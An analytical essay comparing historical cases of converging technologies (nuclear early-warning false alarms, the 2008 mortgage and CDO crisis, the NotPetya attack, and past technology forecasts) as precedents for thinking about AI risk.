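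The theorist Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan in print in the 1990s, gave a more general reason for confidence. A leader who attacks a nuclear power risks losing whole cities, which no likely gain would justify. On this view, leaders have good reason to doubt an alarm, because acting on a false one would be suicidal. Waltz's argument is strongest when a government can wait and still be able to retaliate. Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

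American plans allowed less time to confirm an attack. In the late 1970s, the United States added an option to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way. William Odom, a White House military aide, objected in a 1979 memorandum that the warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack, and that the retaliation would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later argued that the option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

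The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk from false alarms was low. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* counts four serious false alarms, including one in Russia in 1995. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of avoiding war all four times. The real chance of war was probably much lower, but we have to infer that from the procedures rather than from the outcome. Chatham House (2022) notes that researchers still dispute which incidents count as near misses.

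Independent sensors played a large part in stopping these alarms. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. According to PBS, three of the four alarms ended when satellites failed to confirm an attack, and a satellite caused the other. Human judgement mattered too, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that keeping people involved guarantees little if they only follow a checklist. In June 1980, trained officers reached a conclusion within minutes but took half an hour to act on it fully.

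Podvig accepts much of both positions. He thinks the Soviet procedures made an accidental war in 1983 very unlikely, but still regards nuclear command systems as complex, tightly coupled and prone to normal accidents. That seems right, because Waltz's explanation of why a calm government would hesitate may not apply to the case that worries Sagan, a frightened government with a few minutes to decide.

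### How governments loosened the links

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to encode, send and translate. In 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a teleprinter link that let their leaders exchange written messages quickly. In 1976, according to documents from the National Security Archive, they added an agreement on "NUCFLASH" messages, urgent notices of a nuclear incident that might start a war.

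Quick communication did not always lead to understanding. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter in November 1979 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting and was disturbed by his government's complacency.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew could not arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command. Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. The locks guard against theft and rogue officers, but not against a president who gives a valid order because of a false alarm.

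Arms treaties reduced the pressure to act quickly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited defences against missiles, which made each more confident that it could retaliate after an attack. A 1987 treaty abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the American Pershing II in West Germany, which could have reached the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. Intercontinental missiles remained as fast as before, but treaties signed in the later years of the Cold War and afterwards helped to cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today.

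Engineers also fixed the faults that had caused the American alarms. NORAD spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. NORAD also changed the format of the line-check message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct signals from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

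Replacing the whole system took much longer. NORAD began upgrading its computers in 1968 and had not finished when GAO reported in 1981. Hart and Goldwater blamed purchasing rules that treated missile-warning computers like payroll computers, while GAO blamed divided management and an order to use standard computers that were unsuited to the job. In 1985 GAO reported that false events "have not stopped".

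The most ambitious proposal had come much earlier, in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of any country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

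The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to accept either the inspections or the loss of its veto. Under the plan, it would have had to open itself to inspection while only the United States had the bomb. But disarming first would have required the United States to trust a government that allowed no inspectors. The plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

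The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was far weaker. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that even this first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War to build. She also disputes Klyman and Piliero's claim that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where the line was. Governments had to negotiate it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones.

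### Is only AI reinforced by other new technologies?

The nuclear case contradicts the entry in Klyman and Piliero's table that only AI is reinforced by other emerging technologies. Besides rockets, inertial guidance, integrated circuits, digital computers and satellites changed the danger that nuclear weapons posed between the early 1950s and 1970, and all were new. Klyman and Piliero mention in the same article that countries limit the export of missile technology because a warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it. Those limits make sense only if missile technology reinforces nuclear weapons.

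The claim that AI is without precedent would be easier to defend if it were limited to AI's role in its own development. AI systems can now do some of the engineering that improves AI, which has no parallel in the nuclear case. Advances in nuclear weapons, missiles and computers reinforced one another, but the process depended on government budgets and human engineers at every step, including the design of better rockets and of the chips for the Minuteman missile.

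The technologies also differ in how easily they spread. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing when reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists move across borders. Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent to these materials, since only a few countries have large numbers of them. But chips are needed mainly to build a powerful model and run it on a large scale. A state that gives away a bomb has one fewer, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model once a company releases it. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

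States also controlled nuclear weapons from the start, so two governments could settle many issues between themselves. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments, so a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not reach most of the people who decide what to build.

Finally, a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone launches it. The Soviet Union came closest to changing this with Perimeter, a backup system that could send launch orders by rocket if an attack killed the leadership. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed letting it retaliate automatically. According to Podvig, the idea never got enough support, and someone in the chain of command would still have had to decide to launch.

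## Shared models and tight links: the 2008 financial crisis and the NotPetya attack

Separate sensors helped stop the nuclear false alarms, because a fault in a satellite was unlikely to affect a radar as well. In the years before 2008, bankers similarly assumed that homeowners in different parts of the United States were unlikely to stop paying their mortgages all at once, so a large enough collection of risky loans could be nearly safe. Many of the world's largest financial firms made this mistake, and in September 2008 almost all the biggest American firms were in danger of failing within two weeks.

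### What came together in the mortgage market

Securitisation means pooling many loans and selling investors claims on the repayments. The seller usually divides the claims into layers called tranches. Junior tranches take the first losses and pay more interest, while senior ones lose money only after the junior ones are worthless. American housing agencies had long pooled ordinary mortgages, and Wall Street banks began to do the same with subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit records. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it accounted for 22 per cent of all new mortgages.

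Banks found the lower tranches hard to sell, so they built a new product to buy them. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools tranches from many mortgage securities and divides the pool into tranches again. Most of the new tranches got the top credit rating, AAA, even when the old ones were mostly BBB, near the bottom of what cautious investors would accept. In *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American report on the crisis, a Credit Suisse banker says, "We created the investor." CDOs came to buy nearly all the BBB tranches, which gave lenders the money and a motive to make more subprime loans.

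Credit derivatives are contracts whose payout depends on whether a debt goes bad. In a credit default swap, one firm pays a regular premium and another promises to cover losses on the debt. The insurer AIG increased the amount it covered this way from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). No regulator made AIG set aside capital for possible payouts. Banks also used swaps to build "synthetic" CDOs, which paid out according to the performance of mortgage securities they didn't own, so several investors could bet on the same loans. Each loss on these bets was someone else's gain, but a few large firms ended up with many of the losses.

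Computer risk models use past defaults and assumptions about how often loans default together to estimate the chance of a loss. The rating agencies Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's offered software for rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and all three programs used versions of the same model.

Short-term funding means borrowing for a day or a few weeks to hold assets that take years to pay off. Investment banks did much of this borrowing through repurchase agreements, or repo, in which a borrower hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day. The banks also had very little capital relative to their debts. If a firm owes 97 dollars for every 3 dollars of capital, a 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets wipes out that capital.

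Savings that investors moved across borders helped keep borrowing cheap. AAA tranches attracted investors around the world because they seemed safe and paid well. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that low interest rates and foreign money were prerequisites for the credit bubble but did not have to lead to a crisis.

Each of these developments made the others grow. Swaps made CDOs look safer, and high ratings allowed cautious funds to buy them. Repo lenders accepted mortgage securities as collateral, so a bank could borrow against one batch to pay for the next.

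### Two loans and one assumption

Coval and his co-authors use an example to explain how risky loans can produce a safe security, and how that safety can disappear. Two loans each have a 10 per cent chance of default and otherwise repay $1. A bank pools them and sells two securities that promise $1 each. The junior security fails if either loan defaults, and the senior one fails only if both do.

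If the defaults are independent, the chance that both borrowers default is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. The bank has turned two risky loans into one risky security and one fairly safe one. But if the two borrowers always default together, perhaps because they work at the same factory, the chance is 10 per cent, and the senior security is no safer than either loan.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If p is the chance that each loan defaults and ρ is the correlation between them, then

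chance that both default = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation (ρ) | Junior security fails | Senior security fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 10% |

The two percentages in each row add up to 20 because correlation doesn't change how many loans default on average, only who bears the losses. A bank could predict that average perfectly and still misjudge the senior security's risk by a factor of ten.

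The error is far more serious for a whole banking system. Suppose ten banks each hold a senior security, and each security depends on a different pair of loans. If all 20 loans are independent, the chance that all ten securities fail is one in a hundred billion billion. If the loans all move together, it is one in ten. Each bank would face ten times more risk than it thought, but regulators would have no plan for ten failures at once because they expected never to see them.

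Repeating the process magnifies small errors. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs of 100 loans each, with a 5 per cent chance of default on each loan. They then pooled the middle tranches into another CDO, whose middle tranche earned an AAA rating. When they raised the chance of default to 7.5 per cent, that rating fell to the BBB range. At 10 per cent, the tranche lost half its expected payoff. Many real CDOs also consisted of tranches from earlier pools. According to Moody's, 55 per cent of CDOs by value had other structured products as collateral by 2006, up from 2.6 per cent in 1998.

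### Why so many firms failed together

When many parts fail together because they share the same design, supplier or assumption, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Many CDO investors relied on the same ratings, and some had to, because their own rules or government capital standards referred to those ratings. Michael Lamont, who had helped to run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the commission that checking the rating agencies' assumptions "was not what we brought to the table". If every bank had made its own estimate of the correlation, some would have guessed too high and bought fewer CDOs. A similar weakness could arise if many firms came to rely on a few AI models.

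The shared assumption also rested on little evidence, because lenders had made few subprime loans before the late 1990s and there was little record of how such loans would perform in a slump. The loans in a pool often came from the same regions and years. Some earlier CDOs had mixed mortgages with aircraft leases and loans on mobile homes, but several of those assets did badly in the early 2000s. Many in the industry concluded that no manager could understand so many kinds of asset, and moved mainly into mortgages. They continued to claim the benefits of diversification, although their CDOs were now much less diversified.

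House prices then fell across the country and borrowers defaulted in many regions at once. Merrill Lynch had underwritten 30 AAA tranches of mortgage and similar CDOs in 2007, and rating agencies cut 27 of them to junk. Merrill, Citigroup and the Swiss bank UBS had kept many of the supposedly safest tranches for themselves, which suggests that they believed their models and were not just deceiving their customers.

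The losses spread quickly because of the way firms had borrowed. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion from AIG as security for its swaps. GAO explains that the contracts obliged AIG to hand over more collateral if the CDOs lost value or if AIG's own condition worsened. Paying out cash weakened AIG, which could bring further demands. The contracts made the firms tightly coupled, because payments fell due whether or not anyone had worked out what the CDOs were worth.

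Repo lenders could leave even faster. In March 2008 they began to demand more collateral for each dollar they lent to the investment bank Bear Stearns. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he had feared that if Bear Stearns collapsed, its lenders would sell the collateral all at once, prices would crash, and the $2.5 trillion repo market might freeze. The Federal Reserve financed $30 billion of assets so that JPMorgan would buy the firm. Lehman Brothers found no such buyer and went bankrupt on 15 September. Bernanke told the commission that 12 of the 13 most important financial institutions in the United States were at risk of failing "within a period of a week or two".

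A staff paper for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) describes two ways in which one firm's failure can threaten others. In a chain reaction, the failed firm cannot pay what it owes, so its creditors fail too. In a common shock, investors see one firm fail and begin to distrust all firms with similar assets, including those that never did business with it. Both happened in 2008. AIG owed money to many of the world's largest banks, but much of the panic after Lehman Brothers failed came from lenders who suspected that other firms held the same bad securities and could not tell which ones did.

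### Food, fuel and the wider economy

By early 2011 about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and the credit freeze had helped cause a deep recession in many countries. The financial crisis was less directly linked to food and fuel prices. The Cascade researchers count 2008–09 as a polycrisis, but oil and food prices had risen well before the panic. Food riots broke out in Haiti in April 2008, and oil peaked in July at about $147 a barrel. VPM (2009) recounts that oil prices plunged on the day Lehman failed because traders expected a slowdown.

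The September panic therefore cannot have caused the earlier price rises. Expensive oil did raise food prices, since farmers use it for fuel and transport and refiners were turning maize into ethanol. Higher oil prices also left indebted households with less money for their mortgages. Some analysts think investors leaving the housing market pushed commodity prices up further, but economists dispute the size of that effect. After September, the crisis reached poor families mainly through lost wages and exports, and cheaper grain was little help to people who had lost their jobs. Finance, food and fuel probably interacted, but their interaction is much harder to trace than the links between the banks.

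### Rival explanations, and how much was technology

The commission split along party lines over the causes of the crisis. Its six Democratic appointees endorsed the main report, and its four Republican appointees wrote two dissents. One dissent, quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2011), criticized the majority for listing bad events without explaining which ones mattered: "When everything is important, nothing is." In the other, Peter Wallison, a former Reagan administration official, blamed decades of government policy to expand home ownership and denied that credit default swaps had contributed much.

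Housing policy may have encouraged risky lending, but it does not explain the pattern of losses well. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies meant to support home ownership, bought many risky mortgages as the market peaked. Yet their own mortgage securities largely kept their value, and borrowers with similar credit scores were far more likely to default on loans securitised by other firms. The commission also found that a law requiring banks to serve poor neighbourhoods had little to do with subprime lending. Wallison's argument about swaps is stronger, because AIG also got into trouble by lending out securities that its insurance subsidiaries owned.

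Bernanke put more weight on the structure of finance. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2012), he separated the triggers of the crisis, such as subprime losses, from the vulnerabilities that made those losses spread, much as the polycrisis model separates triggers from stresses. The vulnerabilities included heavy borrowing, dependence on short-term funding and securities that hid where the risks were. The explanations that stress leverage and the run on repo complement each other. Lenders have a reason to run on a firm with little capital, and a run forces the firm to sell assets at prices that use up its capital. Both explanations also require lenders to have a reason to doubt the collateral, and they had one because few people understood the mortgage securities.

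None of this requires computers, since panics regularly struck American banks in the nineteenth century and people have always borrowed too much in good times. The commission blamed human action and inaction, not "computer models gone haywire". This slightly overstates the case, because its report also lists flawed computer models among the reasons for Moody's failures.

The models mattered most because of the scale at which they were used. By mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 structured products with a top rating. About 60 per cent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with under 1 per cent of corporate bonds. Analysts could not have rated so many complicated securities without software, which let them apply one assumption about correlation to all of them. People still chose to believe that assumption, and the banks, managers and rating agencies earned fees based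 on the volume sold, so few of them had reason to question it. Technology made an old kind of mistake larger and more uniform, but it was probably not the main reason people made it.

### What governments changed

After the crisis, governments tried to make banks better able to absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel III, agreed in 2010, banks must normally fund at least 7 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets with shareholders' money. They must also keep enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Because many banks may underestimate the risk of the same asset, Basel III also added a cruder limit on borrowing that does not depend on estimates of risk or correlation.

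Under central clearing, a clearing house now stands between the two sides of many standard swaps, collects collateral from both, and pays if one of them fails. This lets regulators see who owes what and makes it harder for a seller to do what AIG did, which was to accumulate promises it had not backed with collateral. But many firms now depend on a few clearing houses, so the failure of one would be very serious.

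Trading halts loosen tight links more directly. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, and regulators added pauses for individual shares after prices briefly collapsed in May 2010. Under current rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The exchanges used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to check whether bad news is true, but it would not have saved Lehman, because its lenders could refuse to renew their loans even while the stock market was closed.

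Bernanke told the commission that reform would fail unless a firm like Goldman Sachs could go bankrupt safely. He wanted a special procedure that would keep a firm's vital parts running while its creditors took losses. In 2012 he said that the new American law allowed regulators to wind down such firms without endangering the rest of the system, as Insurance Journal's *Fed Chairman Bernanke Defends AIG, Bear Stearns Bailouts* (2012) reported.

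The reforms did little to reverse the growth of the largest banks. According to figures given at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), the ten largest banks increased their share of the industry's assets from 25 per cent in 1990 to 55 per cent in 2005, and the commission found the sector even more concentrated after the crisis. Bernanke warned in testimony against imagining "that it is possible to prevent all crises" (Associated Press, 2010).

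### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released malicious software, now known as NotPetya, to cripple organisations in Ukraine. It got in through a tax program that firms across the country used, including the local branches of foreign companies, and spread from those branches to their parent companies' networks around the world. The attackers used a tool that the US National Security Agency had built and that hackers had leaked two months earlier. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had no way of restoring the data and wanted only to do damage.

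Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that reported losses:

| Company | Reported cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Drug production, research and sales stopped, and it could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx | $400 million | Its European delivery business still had delays six weeks later |
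| Maersk | $300 million | Container shipping and port terminals came to a halt |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Food deliveries were disrupted |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and billing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Hospitals lost a dictation and transcription service |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Offices lost email for days and some sales were late |
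| WPP | $15 million | Damage was limited, partly because its systems were not fully integrated |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues compared firms that bought from the eight with similar firms that did not, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The net loss to society may have been smaller, since some of the lost sales went to competitors or were only delayed. But the list leaves out hospitals, government agencies and all of Ukraine. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* gives an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage.

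In a discussion of *Pirates without Borders*, Gofman (2020) asked whether cyber risk is the same as systemic risk. Damage from an attack can spread through computer links, through lost sales, and through firms that stop giving one another credit. The damage from NotPetya did not spread very far. *Pirates without Borders* found no significant losses among the suppliers of the eight companies, or among the customers of their customers. Affected firms used their cash and borrowed more from banks, which let them keep investing and retain their workers. In 2008 the banks were failing, so most firms could not have relied on them for loans.

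People could also work around the damage. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. Its staff handled orders by hand during that time, and volume fell by only 20 per cent. Many customers of the affected companies later found additional suppliers or left.

### Applying the three conditions

The developments behind the 2008 crisis had fairly separate origins. Government agencies pooled mortgages to support home buyers, bankers built the earliest CDOs out of risky company bonds, and repo was an old way for dealers to borrow cash. Computers helped several of these developments grow but did not create them all. Some are financial practices rather than technologies, so the crisis is only partly a case of technological convergence. Its causal links are unusually easy to trace through contracts, collateral demands and ratings.

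There is also good evidence that the combined harm exceeded the sum of the separate harms. Investors lost trillions of dollars when dot-com shares collapsed in 2000–02, but no general banking panic followed, because banks had not financed those shares mainly with overnight loans. Repo had worked for years while lenders trusted the collateral. The mortgage losses did far more damage when they fell on firms that had to renew their borrowing every day.

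NotPetya meets the conditions more simply. Spies and soldiers developed the hacking tools, while companies connected their offices and adopted common software to save money. Investigators have traced how the tools reached the companies' networks. The shared tax program and the networks would not have caused such damage without the attack, and the attack would have stayed mostly in Ukraine without the networks. Almost all the harm to Merck, Maersk and their customers therefore came from the interaction between the attack and the networks. Much of the harm inside Ukraine did not come from that interaction, because the attackers had chosen those targets and would probably have found another way in.

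## Earlier warnings about converging technologies and how they turned out

Historians remember the industrial towns, the war of 1914, the nuclear false alarms and the crash of 2008 because something went wrong, or nearly did. Studying only such cases would suggest that combining technologies usually ends in disaster, so we should also look at forecasts people made before they knew the outcome. Bloch's forecast of trench warfare did well. Three later forecasts, from 1955, 2000 and 2002, are closer to what people now write about AI because each described several new technologies that would together do what no earlier combination had done. Three famous texts can't give us a success rate, but we can see which of their claims held up.

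### Von Neumann on a planet running out of room

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. Most were cheerful, according to The Free Press. The exception was von Neumann, by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who wrote *Can we survive technology?* (1955).

John von Neumann argued that industry had always brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and that "each development increased the effectiveness of the other two". People did not act much faster with faster machines, because human reactions and habits set the pace, so companies, armies and states used the speed to cover larger areas. In his view, this expansion had relieved the strains of growth since the eighteenth century but was now ending because the Earth's size is fixed. He predicted that nuclear weapons would soon make any nation as unstable in war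 as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

Von Neumann's argument comes closer to the full "no precedent" argument than most writing about AI does, because he named an old remedy, expansion, and explained why it would no longer work.

Von Neumann thought it presumptuous to predict whether war would come before 1980, and wrote only that the crisis would probably go far beyond all earlier patterns by then. His other forecasts are easier to check:

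| What von Neumann expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| In a few decades energy might be free, with coal and oil mainly raw materials for chemicals | Reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and people still burn most coal and oil as fuel |
| Computers would control factories and help with logistics and economic planning | They do all of this |
| People would intervene in the climate on a vast scale within a few decades | Governments have seeded clouds, but none has deliberately changed the climate |
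| Weapons would make all nations less secure | The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads but fought no nuclear war |

Climate control was a respectable idea at the time. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* recounts that the US government set up an advisory committee on weather control in 1953 and that Congress funded rainmaking research in 1958. Von Neumann thought that spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over ice could melt it, for about the cost of building the railways, and that the same knowledge would make "climatic warfare" possible. American aircraft did seed clouds over supply routes during the Vietnam War, and a 1977 treaty banned hostile uses of such methods. The historian James Fleming's *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* describes repeated cycles of weather-control schemes, the latest starting around 2003.

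Carbon dioxide from coal and oil, which von Neumann mentioned only in passing, is what changed the climate. He wrote that it might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and took this as a sign that people could control the climate. The world has warmed by roughly another two degrees since, though nobody planned it. He was right that such changes would tie every nation's affairs together, but he expected them to come from deliberate engineering.

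### Joy on machines that copy themselves

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

Joy feared these technologies because their products might copy themselves, so that one microbe or tiny robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Using the technologies would also require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction "for the first time". His most extreme example was the assembler, a machine, imagined by the engineer Eric Drexler, that would build things molecule by molecule. If assemblers copied themselves without limit, they might consume all life on Earth.

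The three technologies share the ability to copy themselves, but a shared property is not an interaction. Joy argues that they also interact, because growing computer power, combined with advances in physics and genetics, would speed up all of them. This distinction affects the odds. Suppose each technology has an even chance of maturing by a given date, independently of the others. A danger that needs all three then has a one in eight chance of becoming possible, while the chance that at least one matures is seven in eight. Joy mostly feared each technology separately, so the failure of one forecast does not refute the other two.

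Joy's predictions about nanotechnology were the ones that failed. He expected circuits made of single molecules to become very profitable within the decade, and he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years. Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, and chip makers still use silicon. Most products sold as nanotechnology are fine particles and coatings, which do not copy themselves.

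Genetics came closer to what Joy described. In 2002 scientists in New York State made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA they had ordered by post. A Canadian team later rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. As Joy would have predicted, neither team needed a sample of the virus. But he also wrote that knowledge alone would be enough, and both teams were trained scientists with proper laboratories. No terrorist is known to have released an engineered virus.

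For robotics, Joy estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which requires a doubling every 18 months. He thought this might make an intelligent robot possible. It is not yet 2030, but the forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 2000.

### A government programme that promised more than it warned

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge. It called for more research where nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science meet. It argued that living and non-living matter have the same building blocks at the scale of a few billionths of a metre, so tools that work at that scale would bring the fields together. Bainbridge and Roco's *Progressive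 Convergence*, published in a later volume, described this unification as "rapidly taking place today".

This example, like the machine tools Rosenberg studied, involves converging techniques rather than converging risks, but it still tests whether people can foresee what combined technologies will do.

The boldest promises have no useful deadline. *When brains meet computer brawn* (Frauenheim, 2002) reported that "this century" people might link their brains into a global intelligence, live well beyond 100 and upload parts of their personalities to a computer network, if governments and companies invested enough. The 2002 report also listed 20 benefits that might arrive within 10 to 20 years, or by 2022 at the latest. Wearable health sensors and instant access to information arrived on time. Fast links between brains and machines, which were supposed to change factory work and driving, are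 still being tested on a small number of patients.

The Covid-19 vaccines made from messenger RNA are among the best examples of such a combination. They pack genetic instructions into particles of fat about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, and Moderna's scientists settled the sequence for theirs within days of seeing the virus's genome. The vaccines combined three of the four fields, but they were made to prevent a disease rather than to give people new abilities.

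### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, responded to promises like these in *If and Then* (2007). He noticed that many discussions move from something that might happen to a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if scientists could stop ageing, then withholding the treatment would be like murder. That conditional is fair, but some advocates shorten it until anyone who doubts the research today seems complicit in murder. They treat the "if" as a fact, although nobody knows whether the research can succeed.

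Nordmann thinks speculation about future technologies does harm because ethical concern is scarce. While people discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, they paid too little attention to surgeons who were already using electrodes deep in the brain to change patients' movement and mood. Von Neumann's essay fits this criticism, since he devoted pages to deliberate climate control and only a sentence or two to the warming already under way.

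One of Nordmann's examples shows how an extrapolation can depend on an unstated assumption. In 2002 patients using a brain–computer link could send 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at "a similar rate of progress" they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. At the same number of bits per letter, speech at 150 words a minute would take about 6,000 bits a minute. If the speed multiplied by 20 every four years, patients would reach that rate by about 2013. If it instead grew by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would need more than six centuries. We cannot tell from two measurements which kind of growth to expect.

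In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that turned the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease into text at 62 words a minute. The workshop was only slightly too optimistic. Nordmann had doubted that any existing trend led to speech-like communication of thought. His doubt is still partly defensible, because the implant picks up signals for moving the mouth and does not read thoughts.

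Nordmann also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that, since nobody can be sure human-level AI won't exist by 2050, we should consider the possibility that it will. He objected that a lack of certainty is not evidence. By contrast, he thought public debate about global warming was justified because people first established that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

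One reply is that a severe enough danger deserves preparation even if it is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people is as bad, on average, as the certain death of a million. This argument works only if someone can defend the probability, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and say it has a small chance of happening. Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, but that people must be clear about how little they know and should not call such speculation applied ethics.

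Nordmann offers a practical test, which is to look at the visions that justify currently funded research. Human-level AI passes that test today because several large companies openly spend money to build it. People who applied the test in 2007 would have waited, and so would have had less time to prepare.

### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision because he saw technology advancing rapidly but overlooked the people who might slow it down. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant for every home. Protesters, worried scientists, regulators and treaties then drastically slowed the development of nuclear power.

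Their other main example was genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier. Consumer boycotts had since spread, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. The later history is less favourable to their argument, because public resistance affected where the crops spread but did not stop them. Farmers planted modified crops on more than four times as much land in 2019 as in 2000, mostly in the Americas, while Europe largely kept them out.

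Brown and Duguid also made technical forecasts. They thought useful nanotechnology systems were probably decades away, and they were more accurate than Joy about assemblers. But they wrote that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with a five-year-old's ability to learn and use language. AI systems now hold long conversations and write computer code. Brown and Duguid had mocked futurists for extrapolating "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", yet they inferred from AI's slow progress that it would stay slow.

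Brown and Duguid's main point, that technology and society change each other, is hard to deny, but they and Joy disagree about timing. Nuclear power met its strongest resistance after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so that response depended on people surviving the accidents. Joy feared that people would not survive even one accident with a self-copying assembler. Brown and Duguid replied mainly by doubting that such machines were near, so their argument depends on technical forecasts as well as on how society responds.

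### What a warning is worth if the danger has not come

A danger that has not arrived may still be real. Suppose that in 2000 one forecaster put the chance of an engineered plague at 2 per cent a year and another put it at 0.1 per cent. The first forecast implies about a 59 per cent chance of 26 years without one, and the second about a 97 per cent chance. Such a run is therefore evidence for the second forecast over the first, but by less than two to one. It is much stronger evidence against a forecast of 10 per cent a year, which implies only a 6 per cent chance of 26 years without a plague.

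Joy's mistake about assemblers is different because he gave a date. Assemblers may still prove possible, but people have good reason to trust his next date less. If a forecaster could keep postponing the danger without losing credibility, no one could test the forecast.

Warnings can also prevent what they describe. Brown and Duguid call these "self-unfulfilling prophecies", and credit Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells with helping to avert the futures they feared. This probably gives Malthus too much credit, since farmers had many other reasons to grow more food. They also mention the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, which programmers spent years repairing before 2000. It is uncertain how much the warnings helped even in this case, because some countries that prepared much less also had few failures. Showing that a warning worked requires evidence of who acted on it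 and what happened where nobody did.

In a passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, von Neumann wrote that the only safeguard left was a "sequence of small, correct decisions". The Cold War hotline, the locks on warheads and the arms treaties fit that description well, although the people behind them were responding to crises and false alarms more than to his essay.

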